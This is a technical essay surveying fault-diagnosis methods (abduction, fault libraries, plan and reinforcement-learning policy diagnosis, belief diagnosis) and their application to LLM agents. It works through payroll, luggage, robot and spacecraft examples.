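Abduction is also harder to compute in general. *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* restates the main result, which Eiter and Gottlob published in 1995. For a model in propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false, deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above the problems a SAT solver handles.

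The extra level comes from entailment. A solver can show that a set of faults is consistent with the evidence by finding one situation in which both hold. To show that the faults entail the evidence, it must rule out every situation in which the faults are present and the evidence is different. Abduction therefore puts one hard search inside another, and theorists expect that no general method can translate it into a single SAT formula of reasonable size.

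This result describes the worst case, which many diagnostic models avoid. In the payroll example, once the investigator has chosen a mode for each step, simple arithmetic gives both payments. Each candidate is therefore easy to check, and the difficulty is the number of candidates.

### The payroll agent with two fault modes

Suppose the analyst knows of two things that go wrong in payroll runs. A computing step may use last year's rate and produce 40 instead of 60, and a payment step may pay twice. The rules for S1 and T1 are:

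- OLD(S1) → s1 = 40
- TWICE(T1) → paid to A = 2 × (s1 + s2)

S2 and S3 have the same rule as S1, and T2 has a rule equivalent to T1's. Each of the five steps either works normally or fails in its one listed way, so there are 32 possible assignments of modes. The evidence is still that A received 100 and B received 120.

B's payment is more informative. The bonus and B's wages are each 40 or 60, so they add up to 80, 100 or 120. Paying twice would double these totals to 160, 200 or 240. A payment of 120 is possible only if both amounts are 60 and B is paid once, so S2, S3 and T2 all worked.

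A's payment was therefore either s1 + 60 or twice that. If T1 had paid twice, s1 would have to be −10, which S1 cannot produce in either mode. So T1 paid once, and s1 was 40. The only diagnosis is that S1 used the old rate.

The strong model reduces the weak model's four minimal diagnoses to one. It also lets us prove that the other four steps worked, which was never possible with the weak model. Struss and Dressler extended the General Diagnostic Engine to do both, by checking whether a component's known faults would account for the observations.

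The fault library, rather than the abductive method, made it possible to identify S1 in this case. Every mode in the library predicts an exact amount, so by Theseider Dupré's result a consistency-based program with the same library would also have identified S1.

### When the true fault is missing from the library

Now suppose S1 was correct and T1 withheld 20 from A's payment, perhaps because the agent applied a deduction meant for somebody else. The library has no fault mode for this. The bank record is the same as before, so the method again diagnoses S1 as having used the old rate. The derivation is valid and the explanation fits both payments exactly, so nothing in the output indicates a problem. An engineer who acted on it would try to update a rate that was already correct.

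The weak model's list included {T1}, but the assumption that steps fail only in the listed ways removed it. Poole observes that consistency-based diagnosis with fault models has to state this assumption as a fact, and that the assumption is "usually false". An abductive knowledge base doesn't have to state it, but an investigator who reads the output as a full list of the possibilities makes the same assumption.

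The error went unnoticed because 20 happens to be the difference between the two rates. With B's payment at 120, the library can explain only payments to A of 100, 120, 200 or 240. If T1 had withheld 10, A would have received 110. The method would then have found no diagnosis, and the analyst would have known that something was missing. A log entry showing that S1 produced 60 would have had the same effect. Checking the favoured explanation's other predictions is therefore worthwhile, especially when it is the only explanation left.

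Abductive diagnosis can also reveal that the model doesn't cover an observation, which consistency-based diagnosis cannot do. Suppose the bank record labels A's payment "partial", and no rule in the model mentions labels. A consistency-based program still returns S1, because the label contradicts nothing. An abductive program has to derive the label as well, and since it can't, it returns no diagnosis. Poole makes this point about unanticipated observations in general. The warning depends on the analyst having put the label in OBS⁺. If the analyst leaves it out as irrelevant, the abductive program also returns S1.

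Some failures have no obvious place in a library organised by component. In *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, Kuhn and de Kleer study interaction faults, in which each component meets its own specification but the combination fails. For example, S1 might correctly report wages in euros to a payment tool that correctly pays out dollars. They call it naive to handle these faults by listing every possible interaction in the model, because that assumes somebody already knows them all.

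### The unknown-fault mode and its cost

The usual remedy is to give every component an extra mode, "unknown fault", which has no rule and so predicts nothing. This mode can never conflict with the evidence, so a fault that nobody anticipated always remains a possible diagnosis.

The drawback is that most of the library's benefit is lost. With three modes for each of the five payroll steps, there are 243 assignments instead of 32. Under the consistency test, 132 of them fit the two payments, up from one. All four of the weak model's minimal diagnoses return, and the investigator can no longer clear any step. The number of assignments also grows much faster with the length of the run. A 40-step run has about 11 million times as many assignments with three modes per step as with two.

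Under strict abduction the remedy has no effect, because a mode that predicts nothing cannot entail the observation. The analyst can get around this with Poole's device of including the value in the hypothesis, as in "T1 has an unknown fault and sent 100". This hypothesis entails the observation, but an equivalent one could be written to entail 99 or 101, so the fit is no evidence for it.

In practice, an analyst would rank known faults above unknown ones, so S1's old rate would come first, with an unknown fault in T1 somewhere below it. That is better than leaving T1 off the list, but the ranking depends on how often faults outside the library occur, and the library contains no information about that.

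Friedrich and colleagues, in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, propose an alternative that takes less work. The analyst writes down what a component can never do, even when it is broken, and allows any other behavior. In the payroll example, a rule that no computed amount is negative would eliminate the previous section's absurd diagnosis, in which B's wages had to be −999,820, but keep {T1}. For models made of simple if–then rules (Horn clauses), they show that finding a first diagnosis takes polynomial time with impossibility rules, but exponential time in the worst case with fault models. Impossibility rules seem well suited to agents because it is easier to say that a payment tool cannot send money to an account that does not exist than to list every way an agent might choose the wrong account.

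### Where a fault library for LLM agents could come from

Engineers know how gates fail because they have tested many identical gates, but there is no comparable record for LLM agents. Huo and colleagues write that no existing work provides a single fault taxonomy covering an agent's tools, memory, security and communication with other agents, or the way faults spread between them.

Some of the faults in a library could come from ordinary software. Tools time out, return incomplete data or change their input format, and engineers can often state what happens next. The old-rate fault is similar because last year's rate is a known number.

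Testers can also inject faults, which means introducing them deliberately and recording what the agent does. Huo and colleagues mention ReliabilityBench, which disrupts the infrastructure around single agents, and MAS-FIRE, which defines a set of faults for multi-agent systems. Injection shows what effects a given fault has, which is the knowledge abduction requires, but it can only test faults that somebody has thought of.

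Failed runs can reveal faults that nobody had thought of. Huo and colleagues cite work by Bouzenia and colleagues that found recurring patterns of bad behaviour in 120 single-agent trajectories. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed agent runs, has its own failure categories. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used list of failures for systems of several cooperating agents.

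Whatever its source, the library will be incomplete at first, and Poole's comparison found that abduction makes it easier to extend. To add a newly discovered fault to an abductive knowledge base, such as somebody fitting undersized batteries, the analyst writes one new hypothesis and one new rule. In the consistency-based version, the analyst also has to find and rewrite every existing rule that the discovery has made false.

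### Testing MAST's categories as fault modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). The modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. The team derived them from 150 recorded runs of multi-agent systems rather than starting with a fixed list. Six expert annotators took part, and the team refined the definitions by repeatedly checking whether annotators agreed. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

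The high kappa of 0.88 shows that trained readers can recognise these failures in a log. A fault mode, however, has to predict what the log or the outcome will contain if the fault is present. Lucas draws the same distinction between empirical associations, which lead from findings to a disorder, and causal rules, which lead from a disorder to findings. MAST's definitions are mostly useful for reasoning from findings to a fault.

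Applying five of the modes to the payroll run shows how much they vary:

| MAST mode | What it predicts in the payroll run | Usable as a fault mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | If the agent repeats T1, A receives 120 twice | Yes, once attached to a particular step |
| Loss of conversation history | S1 uses the old rate, if the new rate was in the lost part | Only with that detail added |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | T1 sends an amount that differs from the one in the agent's reasoning | Partly, since it predicts a difference but no amount |
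| Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong payment | Only together with another fault that made the payment wrong |
| Disobeying the task specification | Something about the result is wrong | No, it adds almost nothing to "abnormal" |

Step repetition is the same fault as "pays twice" in the payroll library, and it can explain an outcome because the effect of repeating a payment is known. Disobeying the specification could explain why A received 100, but it could also explain any other wrong amount. If an analyst writes "T1 disobeyed its instructions and sent 100", the hypothesis entails the observation only because it already includes it, as was the case with the unknown-fault mode.

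An analyst can still use some of the vaguer fault modes to explain a less specific observation. Theseider Dupré's tank model predicts only whether a quantity is above or below its expected value, which is often enough to find a fault. Similarly, a reasoning–action mismatch in T1 entails the observation "the amount sent differs from the amount stated", though not the exact figure of 100. This would direct the investigator to T1, provided somebody had logged the agent's reasoning.

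The same fault in an LLM agent may also have different effects on different runs, so it may not entail the failure it explains. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, argue that entailment is too strict a test even for everyday explanations. A sprinkler explains wet grass, although a tarpaulin could have kept the grass dry. Close contact with a brother who has measles explains why a boy caught the disease, although the contact didn't guarantee that he would. They require only that somebody who came to believe the explanation would then expect the observation, and they prefer the most plausible explanation that meets this requirement.

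By that standard, a lost message explains why the agent used the old rate if agents that lose the message usually use the old rate. Counting how often each MAST mode appears in failed runs can't show whether they do, because it leaves out runs in which the same fault did no harm. To find out, a tester could delete the message from many otherwise identical runs and count how many underpay A.

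## Diagnosing actions: treating a plan or a learned policy as the system

A plan already contains most of a system description, because it lists the actions, puts them in order and specifies what each should achieve. Roos, Witteveen and de Jonge used this to extend diagnosis from circuits to agents. Later researchers applied the idea to agents that follow a learned policy, which has no list of steps.

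### Actions as components, variables as wires

De Jonge and colleagues treat actions as the components and the variables passed from one action to the next as the wires. In the payroll run, for example, the amount for A's wages is a wire from S1 to T1.

An abnormal action may do anything, so each variable it sets gets the value ⊥, for "unknown". The analyst starts from an observed state and works forward through the plan to predict a later state. An action that reads an unknown value will usually produce one too. A set of actions is a diagnosis if marking them abnormal leaves no conflict between the predicted state and the state observed later, where an unknown value is consistent with any observation.

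This test is more lenient than Reiter's. If S2 is abnormal, the bonus is unknown, so both payments are unknown and neither contradicts the bank record. {S2} therefore counts as a diagnosis, although Reiter's definition ruled it out because B's payment was correct. The test only works forward through the plan, so it can't reason back from B's payment to the bonus.

Preferring some diagnoses to others recovers some of the lost evidence. In *Diagnosis of plan execution and the executing agent*, Roos and Witteveen favour "maximum informative" diagnoses, which correctly predict the most observed values. {S1} and {T1} each predict that B receives 120, while {S2} predicts neither payment. This preference therefore leaves {S1} and {T1}, the same two single-step explanations as Reiter's method.

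De Jonge and colleagues report that finding a diagnosis with the fewest faults is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding a diagnosis that is maximum informative and contains nothing superfluous takes only polynomial time. For each variable with a wrong final value, the procedure marks the last action that set it. For A's payment that action is T1, and for the missing suitcase it is the trip to the arrival belt. Both answers are valid diagnoses, but the procedure picks these actions only because they came last. An investigator who used only this procedure on an LLM agent would usually blame the final tool call.

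More observations shorten the list of possible faults. The suitcase's journey from New York to Amsterdam had eight steps, and a fault in any one of them could explain why it didn't arrive. Suppose other passengers' bags from the same flight arrived, and the crews handled all the bags as one load. Then the flight worked, and so did the four steps that loaded, unloaded and carried the bags between aircraft and terminal. This leaves labelling, transport to the sorter and sorting as the possible single faults.

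### Why the action failed

Knowing which action failed is often not enough to prevent the next failure. De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, in *Diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution*, give the example of an aircraft that lands on its belly even though the pilot's plan included extending the landing gear. Primary diagnosis identifies the failed action and, if possible, how it failed. In this case, the gear did not lock. Secondary diagnosis identifies what made the action fail. Here, a faulty sensor indicated that the gear was extended and locked, so the pilot believed the action had succeeded.

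To include causes like the sensor, the analyst adds variables for the equipment, the environment and the agents themselves. A secondary diagnosis is a set of events of the form (v, d, t), where variable v takes the value d at time t. The events must make the prediction compatible with the observations, and each must be a change that can happen. For example, an overheated engine can fail completely, but an aircraft with a broken engine cannot later have only a flat tyre unless somebody repairs the engine. An event can also be an agent's false belief.

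A secondary diagnosis lets the investigator predict further failures. Broken equipment stays broken after the failed action ends, so every later step that uses it is suspect. If the airport's label reader confuses AMS with AMM because it mistakes S for M, it will also send bags for HVS to HVM. The investigator can check whether that has happened.

The analyst can use the same reasoning to test the earlier diagnosis that S1 used last year's pay rate. If all three computing steps read their rates from one table and that table was out of date, each step would have produced 40, and both workers would have received 80. B received 120, so the shared table was not the cause. The analyst should look for something that only S1 used, such as A's timesheet, and can now add it to the model as an environment variable.

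Shared causes, like the dust storm that blocked several rain gauges, also weaken the case for preferring diagnoses with few faults. Roos and Witteveen describe a cart that carries luggage to waiting planes. If the cart breaks down, every later driving action fails. They add causal rules, such as "if the driver is in this abnormal state, later driving actions fail", and look for a small set of causes whose consequences together form a diagnosis. One unwell driver who makes six actions fail may be a simpler explanation than two unrelated faults.

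Neither kind of diagnosis infers who is responsible. For the belly landing, de Jonge and colleagues mention the pilot, the maintenance staff and the airline manager who cut the maintenance budget. Their formal model includes a function that assigns a responsible agent to each action, agent and piece of equipment. The analyst has to supply this function, and the program only looks up the responsible agent in it.

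### Several agents that keep their actions private

When several agents share a plan, one failure can stop many later actions by other agents. *Diagnosing Multi-Agent STRIPS Plans* (Natan, Stern and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate the original fault from its consequences. STRIPS is a planning language in which a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts it requires, and effects, the facts it changes.

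In their example, two trucks in different cities and an airplane deliver two packages in nine steps. Truck 2 should drive a package to its local airport in step 2, but it never gets there. It therefore cannot unload the package at the airport, the airplane cannot load or unload it, and truck 1 cannot load or unload it in the other city. Six actions did not go as planned, but only the drive was an original fault. The method gives every action one of three states:

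- **Healthy:** the preconditions held and the intended effects occurred.
- **Faulty:** the preconditions held, but the intended effects did not occur.
- **Conflicted:** at least one precondition was missing, so the action could not take place.

A program translates the problem into a formula for a SAT solver. The formula has a true-or-false variable for every fact at every time step. It also has three variables for each action, exactly one of which must be true. Its clauses express the three definitions above and keep a fact unchanged if no action affects it. The observations fix the values of the facts they cover. In each solution, the actions marked faulty form a diagnosis. In the delivery example, the solver can mark the drive as faulty and the other five actions as conflicted.

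This distinction would be useful for LLM agents, because one bad step can spoil many later ones. But the version Natan and colleagues tested assumes that a faulty action has no effect at all. Under that assumption, a faulty payment would have left A with nothing, so it cannot explain a payment of 100. The method accepts other fault models, but an analyst has to write them. The method also assumes that the original fault is always inside an agent, never in the environment.

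Agents that work for different organisations may not want to reveal all their actions. In a distributed version of the method, each agent diagnoses only the part of the plan that involves facts it uses, and the agents then combine their results. For instance, the airplane does not know about truck 2's drive, so it cannot tell whether the truck's unloading was faulty or conflicted, and it reports both possibilities. Truck 2 knows about the drive, and its diagnosis rules out the unloading as the original fault. The paper proves that the agents together find the same diagnoses as a central program with all the information, and argues that no agent can infer a fact relevant only to another agent.

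Privacy leaves each agent with less information for ruling out possibilities. The tests covered eight planning domains, with 2,000 faulty runs in each. In the zenotravel domain, the central program took 7 milliseconds on average and returned one diagnosis. In the distributed version, the slowest agent produced about 5,000 local diagnoses, and the process took 3.1 seconds. An improved version starts with the agent that has the fewest possibilities. That agent then passes on what it has ruled out. In the logistics domain, this version took 13 milliseconds, compared with 142 for the central program.

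Even with all the information, the central program often found more than one possible diagnosis. Its average number of diagnoses ranged from one in the zenotravel domain to 115 in the depot domain.

### Learned policies: a simulator instead of a plan

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. It produces a policy, a function that gives an action for every state. Each action depends on the state the previous one led to, so a policy has no fixed list of steps to check.

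*Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024) uses a simulator instead, a function χ(S, a) that gives the state an agent should reach by taking action a in state S. Starting from the first state of a run, the policy and the simulator together generate the whole healthy run. A diagnostic problem exists if an observed state differs from the corresponding simulated state.

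Their example is MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must build up speed to climb the hill on its right. It can accelerate left (L), do nothing (N) or accelerate right (R). The healthy run is R, R, R, N, N, L, L, L, R, R. In the faulty run, every attempt to accelerate left does nothing, so steps 6, 7 and 8 fail and the car misses its goal. The investigator sees only states 0, 5, 7 and 10, where state 5 is the state after the fifth action.

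The first algorithm uses a weak fault model, so it can find when the first fault happened but not what it was:

1. It simulates the healthy run step by step from state 0.
2. At state 5, the simulated and observed states match, so it records 5 as the last match.
3. At state 7 they differ, so it stops and returns steps 5, 6 and 7.

Step 5 should not be on the list, because the fifth action led to a matching state. By a theorem in the same paper, the first failure comes after the last match and no later than the mismatch, so it must be step 6 or 7. The correct answer is 6. The proof assumes that a fault will still be visible at the next observed state. If an earlier fault's effect had cancelled out by state 5, the algorithm would miss that fault and return a window that began too late.

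The second algorithm uses a strong fault model. It receives a list of fault modes, each of which turns some actions into others, and simulates a separate run for each mode. In each simulation, the policy reacts to the states that the fault would have caused. The algorithm deletes a mode when its simulated state differs from an observed one. In the example there are three candidates:

| Fault mode | First step it affects | Result |
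|---|---|---|
| f1: accelerating left does nothing | 6 | Matches states 5 and 7, so it remains |
| f2: accelerating right does nothing | 1 | Deleted at state 5 |
| f3: accelerating left accelerates right | 6 | Deleted at state 7 |

The result is more useful than a time window because an engineer can now inspect whatever makes the car accelerate left.

The algorithm stops as soon as one mode is left and does not check that mode against later observations. This is safe if the true fault is on the list, as the paper assumes. But if the list contained only f2 and f3, the algorithm would delete f2 at state 5 and return f3, even though state 7 contradicts it. Checking the last remaining mode against every observed state would prevent this mistake.

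Natan and colleagues tested both algorithms on MountainCar and three other simulated tasks, with faults that replaced one action with another. They measured only running time, although an investigator would care more about how wide the time windows were and how often several fault modes remained possible. The strong-model algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the number of candidate faults. Both algorithms generally slowed down when fewer states were visible, and in most tasks the largest slowdown came when only the first and last states were visible.

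The method assumes that the world and the policy are deterministic, so each fault mode produces exactly one run. It also assumes that faults are persistent, meaning an action that fails once fails the same way every time. If a fault could come and go, the algorithm might have to consider a healthy and a faulty version of every step. A run of n steps could then have up to 2ⁿ versions for each fault mode.

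### Harder settings and a benchmark

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) describes what changes when these assumptions do not hold. If the environment is stochastic, the same action can lead to different states, so an unexpected state may result from chance rather than a fault. If the policy is stochastic, the investigator may not know which action the agent chose. The log may also omit whole states or some of a state's variables.

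To allow for chance, a score from 0 to 1 replaces the strict comparison and measures how likely the observations are if the agent followed its policy in the simulated environment. A diagnostic problem exists when the score is at or below a chosen threshold. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a component. It can be a type of action, such as every attempt to accelerate left, or one action in one state.

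LLM agents combine most of the conditions that make diagnosis difficult: their output is partly random, their tools and users are unpredictable, and their logs are incomplete. Accurate simulators of the websites and people they deal with are also rare.

The paper provides a benchmark of faulty runs in seven environments. Four are the tasks from 2024, and the others are FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong, which are stochastic. Every environment has ten fault modes except CartPole, which has only two actions and three fault modes. The faults occur with different probabilities, and a fault with a probability of 1.0 is persistent. The benchmark records every state, so testers can hide some to make the problem harder.

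The exact number of trajectories is unclear. The paper lists "a total of 10000 trajectories" for six environments and 3,000 for CartPole. The 10,000 could cover all six environments together, but it is more likely the number for each, because 10,000 to 3,000 matches the ratio of ten fault modes to three. The total would then be 63,000. The paper reports no results for any diagnosis algorithm on these trajectories, so it does not show how well diagnosis works in the harder settings.

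### Remote Agent: a fault outside the model

A diagnosis can identify only what its model includes. In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a program that could plan and run a spacecraft's activities, on the probe Deep Space 1. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that one part of the program made plans and another, the Executive, issued commands to carry them out. A diagnosis engine called Livingstone compared those commands with data from the spacecraft, used a model to infer the spacecraft's state and recommended repairs.

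*Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a page from JPL, which helped develop the program, describes the Executive consulting a "doctor" when equipment did not respond. In tests, the team simulated hardware failures, including a camera switch stuck on and a thruster valve stuck closed.

Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for almost a day before the team noticed a problem. The first sign was that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to shut down, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Havelund, Lowry and colleagues traced the failure to the Executive's code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two of the Executive's threads (tasks that run at the same time) were each waiting for an event that only the other could trigger. The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working properly.

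Livingstone was designed to diagnose the spacecraft, but the fault was in the software that commanded the spacecraft. An engine that keeps running when it has received no command to stop is behaving correctly, so its behavior would have matched a model of the hardware, leaving no discrepancy to diagnose. Engineers on the ground gathered information from the Executive and found the bug later that day.

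More than 300 hours of system testing had missed the bug because it depended on unlikely timing. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found an error with the same pattern in a different part of the Executive. They used a model checker, a program that explores all the possible orders of events in a model of the software. After the flight, they picked out a suspicious section of code by reading it, and a model checker then found the error that had caused the failure.

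Model checking can find a bug before it causes a failure, but it needs code that somebody can translate into a model. It could check the ordinary software around an LLM, such as the code that schedules tool calls. It would help much less with the LLM's choices, which come from learned weights rather than written rules.

### When the agent carries out a bad decision

An analyst could have included the Executive as a component, since de Jonge and colleagues allow agents to have software faults. That would not help with a decision fault, in which the plan or policy calls for the wrong action and the agent performs it as intended. In an execution fault, by contrast, what happens departs from the plan or policy.

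Suppose the MountainCar policy were badly trained and accelerated the car left when it should have accelerated it right. The simulator uses the same policy, so it would predict the same wrong action and the same states. Neither algorithm would detect a problem, even though the car would fail to climb the hill.

Plan diagnosis has the same limit. De Jonge and colleagues give the example of a pilot who diverts to another airport in bad weather. The luggage ends up in the wrong place because the pilot changed the plan, rather than failing to carry it out. Their method requires the plan that was actually executed as input, so it cannot identify the change as the cause. Similarly, they exclude the work of Birnbaum and colleagues from their framework because it diagnoses planning rather than execution.

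In the payroll example, suppose the agent misreads a memo and decides to deduct 20 from A's pay. It plans to send A 100, T1 sends 100, and the bank record shows 100. If the analyst uses the agent's plan as the system description, every action is healthy and the diagnosis is empty. If the analyst uses the employer's rules instead, A should have received 120, so the underpayment is a symptom again. But even if a log showed that T1 was the abnormal step, the analyst could not tell from it that the agent had misread the memo.

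Most faults in LLM agents are probably decision faults, because calendars and payment tools normally execute the agent's commands correctly. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the calendar has done what it was told. Execution faults also occur, such as when a tool times out or the agent sends a different amount from the one in its reasoning. An investigator can find these by comparing the agent's intended action with the result. To find a bad decision, the investigator needs a separate standard for what the agent should have chosen, given the information it had.

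## Diagnosing what the agent believed

An agent's action can be appropriate given what the agent believes and still do harm. Suppose worker A earns 10 an hour and worked six hours, but the payroll agent believes A worked four. S1 multiplies 4 by 10 to get 40, T1 adds the bonus of 60, and A receives 100 instead of 120. Every calculation is correct, so an engineer who checked S1's arithmetic would find nothing to repair.

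At least three accounts of the agent's beliefs fit this payment. The timesheet may have shown four hours, which would have given the agent good reason for its false belief. The timesheet may have shown six hours and the agent misread it. Or the agent may have known that A worked six hours and paid for four anyway. If the timesheet was wrong, it needs correcting, and if the agent misread it, the way the agent reads documents needs to change. Knowingly underpaying A would be much more serious, because better information would not have prevented it.

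To tell these accounts apart, a system description has to state separately what is true and what the agent believes. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, uses a logic with an operator K, where Kα means that the agent takes α to be true. The false belief about A's hours is then:

hours = 6 ∧ K(hours = 4)

The logic represents the agent's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. The real world does not have to be in that set, which allows the agent to have false beliefs.

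Belle explains a failed goal by finding a different course of action, or an extra piece of knowledge, that would have let the agent achieve it. "A worked six hours" is such an explanation if the agent underpaid A because the timesheet was wrong or the agent misread it, but not if the agent underpaid A knowingly, since it already knew A's hours.

### From what is broken to what happened

A true belief can become false partway through a run, so an investigator needs the order of events as well as a list of faulty components. McIlraith defines an explanatory diagnosis as a sequence of actions or events that meets two conditions:

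1. The system description and the known facts about the starting state entail that the observations hold after the sequence.
2. They also entail that each event was possible at the point where it occurred.

The definition uses the situation calculus, a logic in which each action produces a new situation and facts can change between situations. A bulb can therefore be healthy before somebody drops the flashlight and abnormal afterwards.

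Suppose the flashlight was on, with every part working, and now gives no light. Any one of five events could explain this: somebody turned it off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it or crushed the bulb. Turning it off breaks nothing, so a list of broken components would leave that explanation out. The events also have different side effects that an investigator can look for. For instance, soaking the flashlight ruins the battery, while crushing the bulb does not.

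Finding such a sequence is the same kind of problem as planning. A planning program takes a starting state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal. If the goal is the observation and the list contains everything that might have happened, the plan it finds is an explanation. *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2010) established this correspondence formally, and the paper's first experiments suggested that existing planners could generate diagnoses efficiently.

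However, an ordinary planner's explanation can leave out actions the agent took. If the agent did A and then B, the planner might explain a surprising observation by proposing that only C happened. Habering and colleagues prevent this by adding an ordering action for each log entry, so that the planner can reach its goal only by including every logged action, or a faulty version of it, in the right order. Such explanations are called history-based diagnoses, which Iwan (2002) developed for robots that discover the world is not as they expected.

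### A letter that did not arrive

*Belief Management for High-Level Robot Programs* (Gspandl, Pill and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of an office delivery robot. The robot's log contains three actions: pick up the letter, go to room 1, and drop the letter. The robot then checks for the letter, and the sensor reading contradicts what the robot expected.

A history-based diagnosis can change the log in two ways. A variation replaces a logged action with a way it could have gone wrong, and an insertion adds an event outside the robot's control. The new history must be physically possible and must match the sensor readings, unless it treats a reading as one of the faults. Three histories explain the missing letter:

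| Rival history | Where the letter is | What was wrong with the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot failed to pick up the letter, went to room 1 and dropped nothing | Where it started | It wrongly believed from the first step that it was carrying the letter |
| All three actions worked, but the sensor reading was wrong | In room 1 | Nothing yet, but it will be wrong if it trusts the reading |
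| The robot picked up the letter, somebody snatched it on the way, and the robot dropped nothing | With whoever took it | Its belief that it was carrying the letter was true at first and then became false |

The wrong sensor reading is a single fault and leaves the logged actions unchanged. The other two histories each make two changes: either a failed pickup or a theft, followed by a drop that releases nothing. Counting changes would therefore favour the sensor error, even if the sensor hardly ever fails. Gspandl and colleagues instead assign a penalty to every variation and insertion, and prefer the history with the lowest total. The robot resets its beliefs to match that history and carries on. It also keeps alternative histories in case later readings contradict the one it chose.

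The number of candidate histories grows very quickly with the length of the log. The upper bound is:

H = ((m + 1) × (n⁰ + n¹ + … + nᵏ))ˡ

Here l is the number of logged actions, m is the number of ways each action can go wrong, n is the number of different outside events, and k is the maximum number of outside events that can follow one action. Suppose each action can go wrong in two ways, and the only outside event is a theft, which can happen at most once after each action. Each action then has three versions, one correct and two faulty, and either a theft or nothing follows it, which makes six possibilities per action. Three actions give 6³ = 216 candidates, and ten give about 60 million.

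Many of these candidates are impossible. For example, nobody can snatch a letter that the robot never picked up. Limiting the total number of changes rules out far more. With at most one change to a ten-action log, the 60 million candidates fall to 30, and with at most two changes there are no more than 465. Such a limit is a slightly looser form of the single-fault assumption, and it carries the same risk when one cause produces several faults. A limit of one change would exclude both the failed pickup and the theft, because each also changes the drop.

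### Testing belief repair on robots

Gspandl and colleagues simulated two delivery robots, one that repaired its beliefs in this way and one that did not. Each had to move three objects around an office building with 59 rooms and 12 hallway segments, which took about 40 actions if nothing went wrong. The researchers ran 50 missions ten times each for every combination of four fault scenarios and three sensing rates. The table shows the percentage of missions each robot completed at the highest and lowest sensing rates.

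| Faults in the simulation | Sensing after every action: without repair / with repair | Sensing after every third action: without repair / with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of pickups fail and 20% take the wrong object | 100 / 100 | 31 / 99 |
| Also, 30% of drops fail | 51 / 100 | 20 / 99 |
| Also, 5% of sensing actions fail | 18 / 96 | 17 / 71 |
| Also, people snatch objects with 20% probability | 6 / 77 | 3 / 52 |

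Belief repair helped most when the robot acted several times between sensor readings, because a robot without belief repair kept acting on its mistaken belief. But it was slow in the hardest scenario, where runs with sensing after every action averaged 845 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds without belief repair.

These figures measure deliveries, so they don't show how often the robot chose the true history. A robot that guesses wrong can look again and switch to another history in its pool, whereas an investigator usually has only the log of a finished run. The simulation was also favourable because the robot's model included every kind of fault that occurred. Gspandl and colleagues leave open how to handle unmodelled faults.

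Correcting a false belief may not be enough if its cause remains. Habering and colleagues tested this in simulated games of the RoboCup Logistics League, in which teams of three robots make products by moving workpieces between machines. At the lowest failure rate tested, 28.1% of plans failed without diagnosis, 25.3% failed with ordinary history-based diagnosis, and 5.5% failed when the diagnosis also included a model of the robot's hardware.

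A miscalibrated gripper keeps causing failures, like the airport's faulty label reader. With the hardware model, the robot can recalibrate the gripper, or stop and ask for help if the gripper is broken. The payroll agent has the same problem if a faulty time clock produced A's timesheet. Paying A the missing 20 would not fix the clock, so the agent would form another false belief next month.

### Agents that disagree about the facts

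In a team, one agent's behaviour can reveal that another agent's belief is false. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied simulated helicopter pilots. A scout and two attackers were to fly to a way-point, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the way-point, so that attacker flew past it with the scout.

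The diagnosis program infers each pilot's beliefs from its plan. A pilot that is still carrying out a plan presumably believes that none of the conditions for ending it have occurred. If a pilot has just begun a plan, it presumably believes that the conditions for starting it hold. For the two attackers, this gives:

- **Still flying:** no way-point, no enemy, no order to halt.
- **Just landed:** way-point reached, no message from the scout.

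The teamwork model requires pilots to agree about these facts, so the contradiction over the way-point is the diagnosis. It works like a conflict between components, since the two beliefs cannot both be true, but it doesn't show which one is false. To resolve the contradiction, the attacker that is still flying can adopt the other's belief, or the two can negotiate.

Inferring beliefs from behaviour can also give the wrong answer. In another test, the scout found the enemy and sent a message telling the attackers to join it, but the message was lost. The attackers kept waiting on the ground, which was correct given that they had received no message. Their behaviour was also consistent with an order to halt from headquarters. The program chose randomly between these two explanations and picked the order to halt, so it detected the failure but misdiagnosed it.

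A false belief that the whole team shares produces no disagreement. If all three pilots had missed the way-point, they would have flown on together and the program would have found nothing wrong. Kaminka and Tambe describe a similar case in which the scout never identifies the enemy, and all three pilots keep following the same plan without making progress.

Sometimes the false belief is itself what needs explaining. In Yu, Wen and Liu's *Multi-agent Epistemic Explanatory Diagnosis via Reasoning about Actions* (2013), Ann leaves a watch in her desk drawer, and her colleagues Bob and Carl know it is there. While she is away, the watch disappears. Writing p for "the watch is in Ann's drawer", the observation is:

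¬p ∧ K(Ann, p)

An explanation has to account for both the missing watch and Ann's belief that it is still there. Bob may have moved it to the desktop and then to his own drawer while Ann was away. If Ann had watched him do it, the watch would be missing but she would not believe it was still there. The model therefore has to specify who can see each action, so that Ann cannot distinguish Bob's secret move from nothing happening.

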